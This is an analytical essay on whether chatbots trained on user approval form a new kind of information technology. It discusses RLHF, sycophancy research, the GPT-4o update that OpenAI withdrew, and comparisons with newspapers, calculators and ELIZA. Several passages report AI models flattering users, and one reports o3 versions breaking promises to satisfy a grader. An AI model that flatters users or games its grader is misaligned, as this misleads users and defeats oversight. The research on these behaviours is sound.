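# Whether Conversational AI Differs from Earlier Information Technologies Because It Is Trained on User Approval

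## The argument and how chatbots are trained

A chatbot, or conversational AI, uses a large language model to answer users in dialogue. A large language model is software that has learned from a huge body of text to produce more text; ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all rely on one. People ask chatbots things they would once have looked up in a book or typed into a search engine, and they also ask for advice about their own lives. Developers train chatbots partly on whether people like the answers, which nobody ever did with a book or a calculator. Some writers hold that this makes chatbots a new kind of information technology.

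Suppose someone leaves their sister off the guest list for a party, the sister is furious, and the host wants to know who is right. A book on family quarrels has the same text whether the host or the sister reads it. A calculator can't answer the question. A search engine lists existing pages, and the wording of the search affects which ones appear. Oleg Urminsky, a researcher at the University of Chicago's business school, explains in Chicago Booth Review's *Should AI Disagree with You?* (2026) that a search for the health benefits of caffeine brings up mostly benefits and a search for its risks mostly risks. A search for reasons to avoid a sister presumably brings up mostly reasons to avoid her. A social media feed shows posts that its software predicts the user will react to, without the user asking a question. A chatbot writes a new answer about this quarrel for the host, whose account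 is its only information about what happened.

In a 2026 study in *Science*, Myra Cheng and colleagues had people discuss a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot over eight rounds. The Decoder reproduced two of the conversations, both about a decision not to invite a sibling. The flattering chatbot endorsed the decision and praised the user's efforts to communicate. The other called the exclusion unjustified and pushed the user to consider the sibling's side. Language models can evidently produce both replies, so it matters what pushes a commercial chatbot towards one or the other.

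### The four premises

Set out in full, the argument goes like this:

1. The makers of earlier information technologies did not use the user's approval as a target.
2. The makers of chatbots train them on it.
3. That training makes chatbots affirm the individual user, that is, tell users that they, their beliefs or their actions are right or good.
4. Chatbots are therefore a different kind of technology, and past experience with new media offers little reassurance about them.

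The first premise is sweeping, and a single counterexample would refute it. The third is that chatbots affirm people because they are trained on approval, a causal claim that is harder to establish than it looks. There is good evidence that chatbots affirm people a great deal. Cheng's team took posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, and kept the cases in which human readers largely agreed that the poster had. One poster, for example, had left trash in a park that had no trash cans. According to Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships*, 11 leading models endorsed what such posters had done in 51% of cases on average. But counting affirming answers does not establish that training on approval caused them.

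The fourth premise is a conclusion with two halves, and either could be true without the other. Chatbots could differ in kind from all earlier technologies and still do little harm. Or they could closely resemble an earlier technology with a bad record, in which case past experience would not be reassuring because of that record, rather than because chatbots are new.

People usually make this argument in reply to the claim that every new medium has frightened somebody. Komninou (2026), in *We’ve Been Here Before*, begins as most versions of that claim do, with Plato's *Phaedrus*, in which Socrates tells a story about how writing would harm memory and give people the illusion of knowledge. Fortune (2026) adds the Benedictine abbot Johannes Trithemius, who insisted that printed books would never equal handwritten ones, and the alarm over calculators in American classrooms in the 1970s and 1980s.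 In more technical work, Kallel and El Louadi (2026), in *The tragedy of the cognitive commons*, include the long record of "comparable cognitive alarms" among their five criticisms of an economic model in which AI reduces a society's shared knowledge.

The reply is that people worried about earlier technologies but coped, so they will probably cope again. This induction does not require that the old fears were groundless. Komninou grants that Socrates had a point, since people do now rely on written records for what they once memorised. The approval argument is an objection to that inference, not to the history behind it. An induction from writing, print and calculators applies to chatbots only if chatbots resemble them in the respects that matter, and a page does not change to flatter its reader.

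The approval argument supports the worry that chatbots' answers are biased toward what users approve of, but not the worry that people will lose skills by relying on chatbots. Socrates and the critics of calculators feared that people would lose a skill by handing it over to a device. A blunt chatbot that never flattered anyone could do the same damage, so the comparison with earlier technologies still applies to that fear.

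### From internet text to chatbot

How far the second premise holds depends on the details of training. Chatbots are trained in several stages, and approval plays no direct part in some of them.

The first stage is next-word prediction. The model begins as a huge collection of adjustable numbers set more or less at random. A training program feeds it a stretch of existing text with the next word hidden, and the model gives every word in its vocabulary a probability. (Strictly, models work with pieces of words.) A loss function then turns that output into a single number, the loss. The higher the probability the model gave the hidden word, the smaller the loss. The program changes the adjustable numbers slightly in the direction that would have reduced the loss, then repeats the process with new stretches of text a huge number of times.

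Pretraining judges a model only on how well it predicts the next word in existing text, so user approval plays no part. Yet a model can still pick up flattery at this stage. In *AI chatbots can prioritize flattery over facts*, Eisikovits and Turner name internet text as the first source of the problem, because people flatter each other in writing and the model learns from what they wrote. This explanation competes with the third premise, or at least adds to it.

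After this stage, a model does little except continue text. Given the question about the sister, it might produce three more questions, or a forum thread with several people arguing. Developers therefore train it to imitate sample answers, a step called supervised fine-tuning. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes training on "ideal responses written by humans or existing models". As in the first stage, the model predicts each next word, this time of the sample answer, and the loss is larger where its prediction was poor. The training now reflects someone's taste, because someone decided which answers were ideal, but the model is still copying and no one has scored its own answers.

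Reinforcement learning is the first training stage that scores the model's answers. The model writes several answers to a prompt, each answer gets a number called a reward, and the training program adjusts the model to make answers like the high-scoring ones more likely and answers like the low-scoring ones less likely. The two earlier stages instead minimize a loss, which measures how far the model's output is from an existing text. Because a reward can be given to anything the model writes, without a text to compare it to, reinforcement learning can lead the model to answers that no person has written.

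In preference training, the scores come from people's comparisons. Raters look at two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. A model writes too many answers during training for people to rate them all, so developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict which answer the raters would pick, and use its prediction as the reward. If raters slightly prefer gentler replies to questions like the one about the sister, the reward model will give gentler replies slightly higher scores, and training will make the chatbot gentler on all such questions, including many that no rater saw. This procedure is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

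The second premise, as people usually state it, treats the rater and the user as the same person. TIME, for example, sums up RLHF as "The happier the user, the higher the number", which skips two steps. The person comparing the answers is typically paid to do so and has no personal stake in the user's problem. The number is a prediction of that person's judgement, and it may be wrong. Users' own approval enters when a developer also trains on their reactions. OpenAI did this with thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks in an April 2025 update to GPT-4o, which it withdrew within days because the model had become too flattering.

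Rewards can also come from a program that checks the model's answers. The program compares the model's solution to a mathematics problem with the known result, or runs the model's code against a set of tests. The score depends on whether the answer is correct, not on how pleasant it is to read. OpenAI says it tries to reward correctness, helpfulness, safety, agreement with its written rules for model behaviour, and answers that users like. It adds that the relative weight of these signals shapes how the finished model behaves.

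So the second premise is true of one part of the training, and how much that part matters probably varies with the question. When someone asks for personal advice, such as whether it was right to leave the sister out, no program can check the answer, so the score has to rest on somebody's judgement or on a written principle. These are also the questions on which people most want to hear that they were right. Eisikovits and Turner point to Anthropic's "Constitutional AI", which tries to teach a chatbot to follow principles rather than mirror what users prefer.

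### Who makes the argument

No single author makes the whole argument, and those who make parts of it disagree about what follows from them. Urminsky comes closest to a full version. In Chicago Booth Review, Urminsky describes Google as a product built to find the most relevant pages, with some vetting for quality based on whether other sites link to them. A chatbot, in Urminsky's account, is built on text prediction and then trained further to select among possible replies by the question "Which one do people give a thumbs up to?" The result is a plausible continuation of the conversation that is also what people want to hear. This account covers the first premise, at least for search engines, as well as the second and third.

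Urminsky does not take the fourth step, and the research behind the interview would make it awkward to defend. The studies found "quite parallel results" for chatbots and for Google, which had no training on thumbs-up clicks. With both, people tended to phrase questions to suit what they already believed, and the answers suited those beliefs too.

LawZero, a nonprofit that works on AI safety, gives a reason to expect approval to prevail over other goals. Its *Are you the customer, or the product?* describes a user who has made money for three months running and wants to quit a job to day-trade. A chatbot could keep the user talking with questions and offers of a daily check-in, say that the user has a real edge, or explain that three months is too short to tell skill from luck and ask about losses, taxes and savings. The user's reaction to any of these replies is cheap to collect, while finding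 out whether the advice was good is slow and expensive. LawZero argues that the measure of success therefore drifts over time from whether the answer was correct to "Did the person seem happy?" This is a plausible account of incentives, but it is weaker as a description of any given model, because developers also pay for evidence of whether advice is good.

Shaoshuai Meng of Peking University links the second premise to the third in a letter to *Science*, quoted by Simanaitis (2026). Meng calls sycophancy, meaning affirmation that the facts or the user's interests do not warrant, "a predictable by-product of reinforcement signals derived from user preference". Meng also notes that people are likely to flatter one another. The philosopher Carissa Véliz states the third premise more bluntly in the Harvard Gazette (2026), saying that chatbots "will say whatever human beings prefer".

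People often attribute the worry to Anat Perry, a social psychologist at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, because of *In defense of social friction* (2026), a commentary that *Science* published alongside Cheng's study. Perry's complaint is about the market. In Neuroscience News' *How AI “Sycophancy” Warps Human Judgment*, Perry allows that developers could in principle optimise AI for people's long-term development, but says such priorities "do not naturally align with engagement-driven metrics". Engagement is what users do with a product, such as staying or coming back, which is different from approving of an answer. Companies that sell other products pursue engagement too.

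Writers who compare chatbots with books come closer to the fourth premise, though mostly through different arguments. In an essay quoted at length in *The customer is always wrong* (Lawyers, Guns & Money, 2025), the historian David Bell argues that readers follow a book's lead and put their own convictions at risk, whereas ChatGPT "follows my lead, not the reverse". He says it has often called his questions great and has never called one wrong. Bell attributes this to ChatGPT being a commercial internet product, because such products give people more of whatever they have shown an appetite for. That explanation distinguishes chatbots from Enlightenment philosophy but not from YouTube.

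Doug Smith, a critic of screen addiction, asserts in Mind Matters' *Why Do Chatbots Lead Learners Astray?* that "Books and chatbots are ontologically different." Smith argues that a book has a human author with an argument to make, while a chatbot generates words without either and has an interface designed to win trust. Both points would apply even to a chatbot that was never trained on human ratings. Rushkoff (2025), in *Your agents are not your friends*, instead distinguishes traditional machines from "cybernetic" ones, which adjust to feedback from the world. AI is the latest of these, and Rushkoff thinks it is geared toward pleasing the user, but the standard example of a cybernetic machine is a thermostat, which is not trained on user approval.

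None of these writers combines all four premises. In *AI Chatbots and Trust*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) denies that flattery is inherent to the technology and calls it "a design decision by the companies", made for profit. His view is compatible with the second and third premises, since a company can decide to train on approval and get flattery as a result. But it counts against reading the fourth as a claim about what chatbots inherently are.

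The main objection to the argument attacks its first premise. Recommender systems, the software that picks and orders existing items for each user of a feed or a video site, have optimised for users' reactions since well before ChatGPT. Rozado's *The Age of AI Flattery* treats the two cases as continuous. It says that earlier media had already drifted towards clickbait and flattering content, and that AI that companies build to please may go the same way. A defender can answer that a click is not approval, or that picking a post is not the same as writing one for the person who asked. If those answers fail, the argument no longer shows that chatbots are a new kind of technology. That would still not be reassuring, because the precedent would then be social media. Schneier makes this comparison and expects chatbots to do more harm than social media did.

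## What counts as a training objective, as user approval and as a model of the user

Whether recommender systems refute the first premise depends on what counts as approval and as training a product on it. Both phrases have a narrow and a broad sense, and it is easy to argue for a claim in one sense and then conclude it in the other. "A model of the user" is ambiguous in the same way, which matters here because a chatbot can fit its affirmation to a particular person only if it can predict something about that person.

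### Five places where approval can act

A training objective, strictly, is the quantity that training pushes a system to raise or lower, such as the loss in pretraining or the reward in reinforcement learning. Approval affects a product most directly when someone's favourable reaction is used to calculate that quantity, as thumbs-up clicks were in OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o.

People also say that a company "optimises for approval" when the reward doesn't include approval. Approval can still have an influence through the people who supply the labels, the tests used to decide which version to release, the market's selection among products, and the maker's intention.

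A reward computed from labels reflects what the labellers approve of, and the labellers are seldom the users. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang et al., 2022) describes whose preferences shaped InstructGPT, OpenAI's forerunner of ChatGPT. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, most of them English speakers living in the United States or Southeast Asia, who agreed with one another about 73% of the time. Researchers wrote their instructions and settled edge cases in a shared chat room. The prompts came from OpenAI's customers, but the contractors could not see the situation behind a prompt, so the users' approval affected training only through the contractors' guesses about it. The instructions seem to have affected the model more directly. The researchers told the contractors to reward epistemic humility, and they suspect this is partly why the model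 sometimes hedged on simple questions with a fairly clear answer, though presumably few users had asked it to.

Ziegler and colleagues at OpenAI point out in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) that when the same pool of labellers both trains and grades a model, a good grade shows only that the model fits their judgements, not that those judgements capture what anyone cares about.

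Companies run release tests on finished models. According to Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, engineers made many versions of GPT-4o for the April update and used intelligence and safety evaluations to narrow them to a handful. They then gave those to some users in an A/B test, which compares how different groups react to different versions. Users preferred the answers of a version called HH and were more likely to come back to it daily. OpenAI says it launched the update because of such positive signals, although some of its expert testers thought the model "felt" slightly off.

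A test like this supplies far less information than a reward does. Picking one version out of eight gives only as much information about users' tastes as three yes-or-no answers, since 2 × 2 × 2 = 8. ChatGPT showed users pairs of answers millions of times a day, according to *Sam Altman’s Sprint to Correct OpenAI’s Direction and Fend Off Google*, a Wall Street Journal report, and OpenAI trained GPT-4o on a distillation of their choices. A release test can still matter a lot, because the versions may differ in how strongly their training favoured approval. It can also work against the reward, although in April 2025 the two favoured the same behaviour. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (Mallen and Shlegeris, 2025) treats developers' deployment decisions as a separate selection pressure that often penalises what training rewarded.

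The market selects among products after release. When OpenAI planned to retire GPT-4o on 13 February 2026, users protested, partly because they found its successor cold. Fortune (2026) estimates that about 100,000 people still used it every day, or 0.1% of ChatGPT's daily users. Users had already saved the model once, and their affection kept it available without changing its parameters. Readers who keep an agreeable self-help book in print do the same. The paying customer may also not be the user. Ouyang and colleagues mention a customer who wants to maximise the time people spend on a platform, which those people may not want.

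The maker's intention is the least informative of the five, because a company can have several intentions at once and none of them shows what went into the reward. OpenAI's Model Spec, its written rules for model behaviour, already discouraged sycophancy when the company released the flattering update. Yet its management had made daily and weekly return rates key measures of success, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions*, which summarises a New York Times investigation. Futurism's *Sweating AI Bullets* reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, later wanted "better use of user signals", which could mean thumbs-up clicks, time spent, or both.

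### Training on approval and aiming at approval

Even if approval is part of the reward, it doesn't follow that the finished chatbot wants approval and chooses its words to get it. The best-known case against that further claim is *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), an essay by Alex Turner, who has a doctorate in reinforcement learning theory.

The point is easiest to see in the arithmetic. In the simplest kind of reinforcement learning, a reward $r$ for an answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ changes the model's adjustable numbers $\theta$ by

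$$\Delta\theta = \alpha \, r \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x).$$

Here $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model gives that answer, the gradient $\nabla_\theta$ is the direction of change that raises this probability fastest, and $\alpha$ is a small step size. The reward only scales the step. The procedure does not give the model $r$ as an input, and the model need not represent it. Alex Turner describes this with a metaphor in which reward "chisels" patterns of behaviour into the system. For example, a chatbot highly rewarded for gentle answers about family quarrels leaves training with a habit of answering gently.

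Alex Turner sets a demanding test for the further claim. He defines a "reward optimizer" as a system that reliably chooses getting reward without doing the task over doing the task without getting reward. Such a chatbot would choose a thumbs-up without helping over helping without a thumbs-up.

Alex Turner argues that selecting models for high reward need not produce models that aim at reward. Evolution selected for passing on genes but did not produce creatures whose goal is to pass on genes. Selecting for reward also selects equally for whatever goes along with reward in training. If an agent gets its reward only on reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, training favours seeking red objects as strongly as seeking reward. By the same reasoning, if raters consistently prefer gentle answers, training favours plain gentleness as strongly as it favours caring what raters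 think.

That argument has limits, some of them stated in the essay. A later note restricts it to one family of training methods, and Alex Turner had not worked out what changes when the agent starts as a language model. This gap is serious for chatbots because a language model has been trained on a great deal of text about ratings, examiners and flattery before reinforcement learning begins. If its processing already includes something like "a rater would like this", reinforcement learning can strengthen it.

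Mallen and Shlegeris expect training to favour any motivation that leads to behaviour that gets the motivation selected. This could be the aim of getting a high score, or a set of narrow habits that fit the training tasks well. Varied training should favour aiming at the score, because a model that works out what would score well can still do well on an unfamiliar task that none of the habits fit. If developers use only a few kinds of reward, however, a few habits may be enough. They add that current models are far from perfectly adapted to their rewards and that much of their behaviour still comes from pretraining. Habits may be enough in ordinary conversation, since warmth and agreement probably please raters on most topics, but this is a guess.

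*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a model follows its developer or its grader, the automated process that scores its work. The researchers trained two copies of the same model, each on thousands of invented documents. One set described a world in which the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. The other set swapped the two preferences. In the first world, a model should behave honestly if it follows its developer but not if it follows the grader. The researchers then put both copies in a situation where finishing a coding task meant breaking a promise to a supervisor.

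The experiment used intermediate versions of OpenAI's o3 model, taken from a training run that targeted capabilities and included no safety training. A late version broke its promise 87% of the time when the documents described a grader that rewarded completion, and 9% of the time when they described one that rewarded honesty. For an earlier version, the rates were 40% and 24%. Further reinforcement learning had apparently made the model more responsive to what it had learned about the grader. This is good evidence that training a model on a score can lead it to do something close to aiming for that score, though the test is less demanding than Alex Turner's definition.

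The tests are weaker evidence about flattery because they used coding tasks, where the grader is a program. Højmark and colleagues suggest that in ordinary chat the same model might follow rules of thumb about user satisfaction. In the coding-style tests, the o3 versions tended to follow the grader's preferences when these conflicted with those of users or the developer. A chatbot that aimed at its score would try to give answers that the reward model scores highly, and would try to please the user only where it had learned that this also raises the score.

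The approval argument doesn't depend on whether a model tells people they are right out of habit or as a strategy, because the habit can do as much damage. If circumstances changed, a model acting from habit would carry on as before, while one seeking approval would adjust to whatever it learned about its judge. Researchers mostly leave motives out when they study sycophancy. The dictionary sense of the word involves insincere praise for personal gain, but Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?*, treat it as a pattern in a model's output, since most studies cannot observe intent. Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Claims About Language Models*, found that none of the studies they reviewed explicitly measured how people perceive the behaviour. They recommend the term "agreeableness bias" for results obtained without asking people about their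 perceptions.

### Approval, engagement, satisfaction and benefit

User approval means that the person an answer was written for reacts favourably to it. It differs from a paid rater's approval and from engagement, since people can engage with a product they dislike. Satisfaction on reflection is the user's later judgement of the answer, after time to think and perhaps to see how things turned out. User benefit is what serves the user's interests, and the user may never find out whether an answer served them.

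User approval and repeat use often go together. HH, the version of GPT-4o that did best in OpenAI's test, won on both users' preferences and daily returns. But approval and use are separate quantities. Someone who asks a chatbot how to word an apology to a sister might love the answer, send it and not open the app again for a month. Someone whose office runs everything through one chatbot might use it all day while complaining about it. Users can also approve of a wrong answer, for example by clicking thumbs-up after a chatbot tells them that the capital of Australia is Sydney.

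| User | Approval | Engagement | Satisfaction on reflection | Benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loves the answer and leaves | High | Low | Probably high | Probably high |
| Hates the product and stays | Low | High | Low | Could be either |
| Gives a thumbs-up to a falsehood | High | Could be either | High until the error comes out | Low |

A company that trained on engagement would count the grateful sibling as a failure and the office worker as a success, while one that trained on approval would do the opposite. Neither would catch the wrong capital. A rater might, if they knew that the capital is Canberra. OpenAI generally told the InstructGPT contractors to skip comparisons they lacked the expertise to judge, but that helps only when contractors realize they lack it.

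The office worker stays because leaving is impractical, but people also stay with things they enjoy but disapprove of. *We Need Large Language Models Optimized For Our Well-Being* (Anderson, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) describes someone who enjoys smoking and despises the habit, and someone who scrolls through social media over snacks while aware that it isn't doing them good. Either of them would express approval of a sort if asked in the moment, but might not if asked later. Conversely, an athlete can be in real discomfort during training and be glad of it afterwards.

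OpenAI gave a version of this distinction as its first explanation for the flattering update. In a statement quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. The obvious remedy is to reward later outcomes, as Anderson and colleagues want at least one mode of each major chatbot to do. But outcomes such as regret or progress towards a goal are slow and expensive to measure, as LawZero noted, and by the time they appear it is difficult to tell which of many answers caused them.

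Anderson and colleagues list later outcomes without distinguishing satisfaction on reflection, such as reduced regret, from benefits, such as more accurate beliefs. The two are separate in the Sydney case. People who never learn of an error never regret it, so a chatbot trained to minimise regret could still leave them content with false beliefs.

A thumbs-up is also hard to interpret because people approve of things as means as well as ends. Someone who likes a blunt answer about a quarrel may enjoy bluntness for its own sake, or may believe it will save the relationship. If that belief is mistaken, the thumbs-up reflects the mistake as well as a preference. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy argue in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* that reward functions are often distorted in this way, because they mix people's goals with their beliefs about how to reach them. Approval of a false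 answer is usually a case of this, since the person wanted the truth and thought they had it.

### What a model of the user predicts

A user model is any representation that a system uses to predict something about its user. It can be an explicit profile, such as a stored record that the user is vegetarian, lives in Leeds and has a sister. ChatGPT's memory feature, which carries information from one conversation to the next, serves a similar purpose. OpenAI found cases in which memory made sycophancy worse, but had no evidence that it did so broadly.

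A chatbot with an empty memory can still make predictions about its user. Language models learn from text how people's writing relates to who they are and what they think, so a few lines from a user can change the answer. Researchers use this to test for sycophancy. In one common test, which Batzner and colleagues review, the prompt describes its writer, for instance as a 38-year-old doctoral student in computer science at MIT, and the researchers check whether the model's answers shift to suit that description. The test uses no stored profile. The model bases its prediction on the prompt and what it learned in training, which makes the prediction harder to inspect than a stored record and impossible for the user to delete.

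What the system predicts matters more for the approval argument than where it stores the information. For example, an automated tutor might estimate the probability that a pupil can add fractions and use it to choose the next exercise. Suppose the estimate starts at 50%, pupils who have the skill answer correctly 90% of the time, and pupils who lack it guess correctly 20% of the time. A correct answer raises the estimate to 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.10), or about 82%, and a wrong one lowers it to 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.40), or about 11%. This is a model of the user by any reasonable standard, but it contains no information about whether the pupil likes fractions, the tutor or praise.

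It can be hard to tell which kind of prediction a chatbot is making. If it gives the doctoral student a more technical explanation, it has probably used the description to predict what the student knows. If it also tells the student that a shaky opinion is correct, it may have used the same description to predict what would please the student. Batzner and colleagues warn that this kind of test can therefore fail to distinguish personalisation from sycophancy.

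A chatbot can also please people with almost no model of the user. Praise such as "Great question" works on nearly everybody, and agreeing with an opinion requires only reading it. The reward model in ordinary preference training models raters rather than any one user, so it gives the same conversation the same score whoever typed it. A chatbot can therefore learn to flatter people in general without a representation of any particular person's tastes.

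Experiments are needed to determine whether chatbots also learn to predict a particular user's approval. Højmark and colleagues expect any capable model to represent the user, the grader and the developer, because all three matter to its situation. To validate their method, they also trained a model to please users, and it then followed whatever coding style the documents attributed to users. A model can therefore act on a general idea of what users like, but this is not the same as knowing what a particular user likes.

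### A slot machine, a speech and a calculator

A casino might try several payout schedules on its slot machines and keep the one on which people play longest. Playing time is a form of engagement, and it affects the choice of schedule here because the casino wants to increase it and compares schedules by it. If software adjusted the schedule automatically to increase playing time, playing time would be the training objective in the strict sense. Neither process uses the players' approval, and players may hate the machine. The machine can also work without a model of them, because a single schedule can keep many people playing.

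A politician's staff might poll two versions of a speech and keep the lines that people liked. This counts as approval from the audience, or at least from people like them. It shapes the speech through a test before release and through the staff's intention. There is no loss or reward, because the speech is not trained. The speechwriters do have a model of the audience, partly in their heads and partly in the polling tables. They use it to predict what listeners will like. They also aim at approval deliberately, which no one has established that chatbots do. But the finished speech is the same for every listener.

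The calculator has a thumbs-up button under the display and stores every click, but nobody looks at the data, so approval acts in none of the five places. A similar button under a chatbot's answer is therefore no evidence about training unless one knows what the company does with the clicks.

### Strict and loose readings of the first two premises

On the strict reading, approval must be part of the loss or the reward. The first premise is then that no earlier information technology used approval this way, and the second is that chatbots do. On the loose reading, approval can act in any of the five places.

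Books and calculators meet the strict first premise because they aren't trained, so they have no loss or reward that could include approval. Only technologies that learn from data, such as search engines that use click data and feeds that weight people's reactions, could be counterexamples. The strict second premise holds for any chatbot with ordinary preference training if raters' approval counts. If only the user's own approval counts, it holds only where developers train on users' reactions, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o.

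If "trained on user approval" means only "shaped by what users like", the second premise, that conversational AI is trained this way, is easy to establish, because chatbot companies test new versions on users and compete for them. But the first premise, that earlier information technologies were not, is then false. Publishers reprint books that readers love, and a campaign can test a speech in polls and print it as a pamphlet.

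The argument fails if the first premise is read strictly and the second loosely. For instance, evidence that OpenAI once kept GPT-4o available because people were fond of it does not distinguish chatbots from novels. Both premises need the same reading, and only the strict one keeps books and polled speeches from being counterexamples to the first. Recommender systems may still be a counterexample, if the reactions they are trained on record approval and not only engagement.

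## Books, calculators and search engines

Books and calculators satisfy the strict first premise trivially, because nobody trains them. This does little to distinguish them from conversational AI if user approval shaped them in some other way with much the same result. Search engines need separate treatment, because researchers and companies have trained them on users' reactions for more than twenty years.

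### Books and newspapers

One of the oldest complaints about writing is that a text can't adapt to its reader. In Harold Fowler's 1914 translation of Plato's *Phaedrus*, Socrates compares written words to painted figures, which look alive but stay silent when questioned. If you question written words, he says, "they always say only one and the same thing". He adds that they reach everyone, even people with no interest in the subject, and that only their author can defend them against unfair attacks.

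In Plato's *Phaedrus*, Socrates complains that a written text can't answer questions. People who prefer books to chatbots usually treat this as a virtue, because a text that can't answer can't back down either. A chatbot can explain itself and suit the explanation to the person, as Socrates wanted, but this exposes it to a different complaint from the same dialogue. Earlier in it, Phaedrus reports that an orator needs only what is "likely to be approved by the many who sit in judgment". This worry about approval concerns orators, who can watch an audience and adjust.

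Authors and publishers want approval too. An author can write to please, a publisher can reject a manuscript that won't sell, and a shop can return unsold copies. Economists have closely studied this kind of pressure on newspapers.

*The Market for News* (Mullainathan and Shleifer, 2005) models newspapers whose readers like to see their beliefs confirmed. It illustrates slant with a rise in unemployment from 6.1% to 6.3%. One newspaper could run the headline "Recession Fears Grow", quote a gloomy economist and print a photograph of a queue for benefits. Another could run "Turnaround in Sight" and quote a cheerful stock market strategist. Each would leave something out without printing anything false.

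In the model, a paper receives data $d$ and reports $n = d + s$, where $s$ is the slant it adds. A reader who believes $b$ gets this much value from the paper:

$$U = \bar u - \chi s^2 - \phi (n - b)^2 - P.$$

Here $\bar u$ is the basic value of having news and $P$ is the price. The number $\chi$ measures how much readers dislike slant, and $\phi$ how much they dislike news that contradicts them. A paper with no competitors can charge whatever it is worth to its readers, so it earns most by choosing the slant that makes it worth most to them. The result is

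$$n = \frac{\phi}{\chi + \phi}\, b + \frac{\chi}{\chi + \phi}\, d,$$

a weighted average of what readers believe and what the data show. Suppose zero stands for an average economy, readers think the economy is at −3, the data put it at +1, and readers dislike slant and contradiction equally. The paper reports −1, so mildly good news has become mildly bad news.

Competition between newspapers doesn't remove this slant. If all readers share a belief, two competing newspapers slant exactly as much as one would, but charge less. If readers disagree, the newspapers take different positions to avoid a price war, and each slants towards a position 1.5 times as extreme as that of its most extreme readers.

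In *What Drives Media Slant*, Gentzkow and Shapiro (2010) looked for this pattern in real newspapers. From the 2005 record of debates in the US Congress, they picked 1,000 phrases that one party used much more than the other. For example, when referring to the same tax, Republicans said "death tax" 365 times and "estate tax" 46 times, while Democrats said "death tax" 35 times and "estate tax" 195 times. They then counted the 1,000 phrases in the news coverage of 433 daily papers, which had about three-quarters of US daily circulation, and scored each paper by which party's language it resembled.

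Newspapers in Republican areas used more Republican language. Within a single city, newspapers with more Republican language also sold relatively better in the more Republican postcodes. Readers' politics explained roughly 20% of the variation in slant between newspapers, while the owner's identity explained about 4%, which was not statistically significant.

The 20% figure is low partly because the measure of slant is noisy. When Gentzkow and Shapiro used it to score members of Congress, whose politics they could establish independently, only 37% of the variation in scores reflected the members' politics. If the newspaper scores are equally noisy, readers' politics account for more than half of the real variation in slant. A paper might also have made its town Republican, instead of the town's politics shaping the paper. To check, the researchers used church attendance, which predicts people's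 politics and which a local paper is unlikely to change, and the relationship held. Their index compares papers only with one another, so it doesn't measure how far any of them strayed from the truth.

So the loose version of the first premise is false for print. Readers' tastes have shaped newspapers a good deal, through editors' choices and sales. In the model, a newspaper chooses content to maximise something close to approval, minus a penalty for distortion. Critics say much the same of chatbots.

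A defender of the argument can reply that this slant suits an audience and that the text stays fixed once printed. If the host and the sister live in the same town, they get the same newspaper and the same slant. An advice column that sold copies by siding with hosts would still reach the sister, who could write in to complain.

A fixed text also makes slant easier to correct. Mullainathan and Shleifer imagine a conscientious reader who buys two papers that slant in opposite directions. Each prints the facts the other omits, so the reader gets all of them. Reading two papers that slant the same way doesn't correct the slant, because the more slanted one adds no facts to the other. Someone who consults two chatbots may have the same problem if each tends to agree with the user.

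Writers can flatter their readership in print, but they can't flatter one reader about a particular quarrel, as a chatbot can. This difference is real, but it comes from what chatbots can do and would remain even if no company had ever trained one on user approval.

### Calculators

A calculator's answer depends on the keys pressed, not on what the user hopes to see. Anyone who enters 37 × 48 on a working calculator gets 1,776. For 1 + 2 × 3, a cheap calculator that works from left to right shows 9, while a scientific one multiplies first and shows 7. The designer chose the order of operations, but each device gives every user the same answer. An online mortgage calculator uses facts about its user, such as income, but it puts them into a fixed formula, so a borrower who wants a bigger loan can get a more pleasing figure only by entering false information.

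Buyers' approval affects the design of calculators, since manufacturers notice if people prefer large keys. But it can't affect the answers without making them wrong. A shopkeeper would return a calculator designed to please them by slightly overstating their takings.

This makes the calculator the argument's clearest case. The first premise holds on the strict reading and, for the calculator's answers, on the loose reading too. But the calculator is also the least representative case, because an arithmetic problem has one right answer that anyone can check. Even a manufacturer that cared only about approval would make calculators that add correctly, because people approve of those.

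Comparing a calculator with a chatbot therefore mixes up differences in how they are made with differences in what people ask them. Chatbots are partly trained on mathematics problems with known solutions, where approval also has little influence. A fair test of the effect of approval would put the same question to both, but no calculator can accept the question about the sister.

### ELIZA, Clippy and praise from a computer

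Some early programs did hold conversations or take account of their users, which makes them a closer comparison.

Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, created ELIZA in 1966 to imitate a psychotherapist who restates whatever the patient says. Prospect's *Your chatbot doesn’t love you* (2025) quotes his example of a rule, which turns "I am BLAH" into "How long have you been BLAH" whatever BLAH means. If someone typed "I am furious with my sister", ELIZA might ask how long they had been furious with her. The program had no means of taking a side in the quarrel, yet users felt that it understood them. Weizenbaum had written the rules in advance, and users' reactions did not change them.

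ELIZA had almost no model of its user, whereas Microsoft's Lumiere project in the 1990s largely aimed to build one. Its researchers used probabilities to estimate what a person was trying to do, and whether they would want help, from their recent actions in a program such as a spreadsheet. For example, someone who opened one menu after another without choosing anything was probably looking for something. A simpler version of this work went into the Office Assistant of Office 97, whose best-known character was the paperclip Clippy. The system predicted people's goals and their need for help but not what they would like, and many users disliked Clippy.

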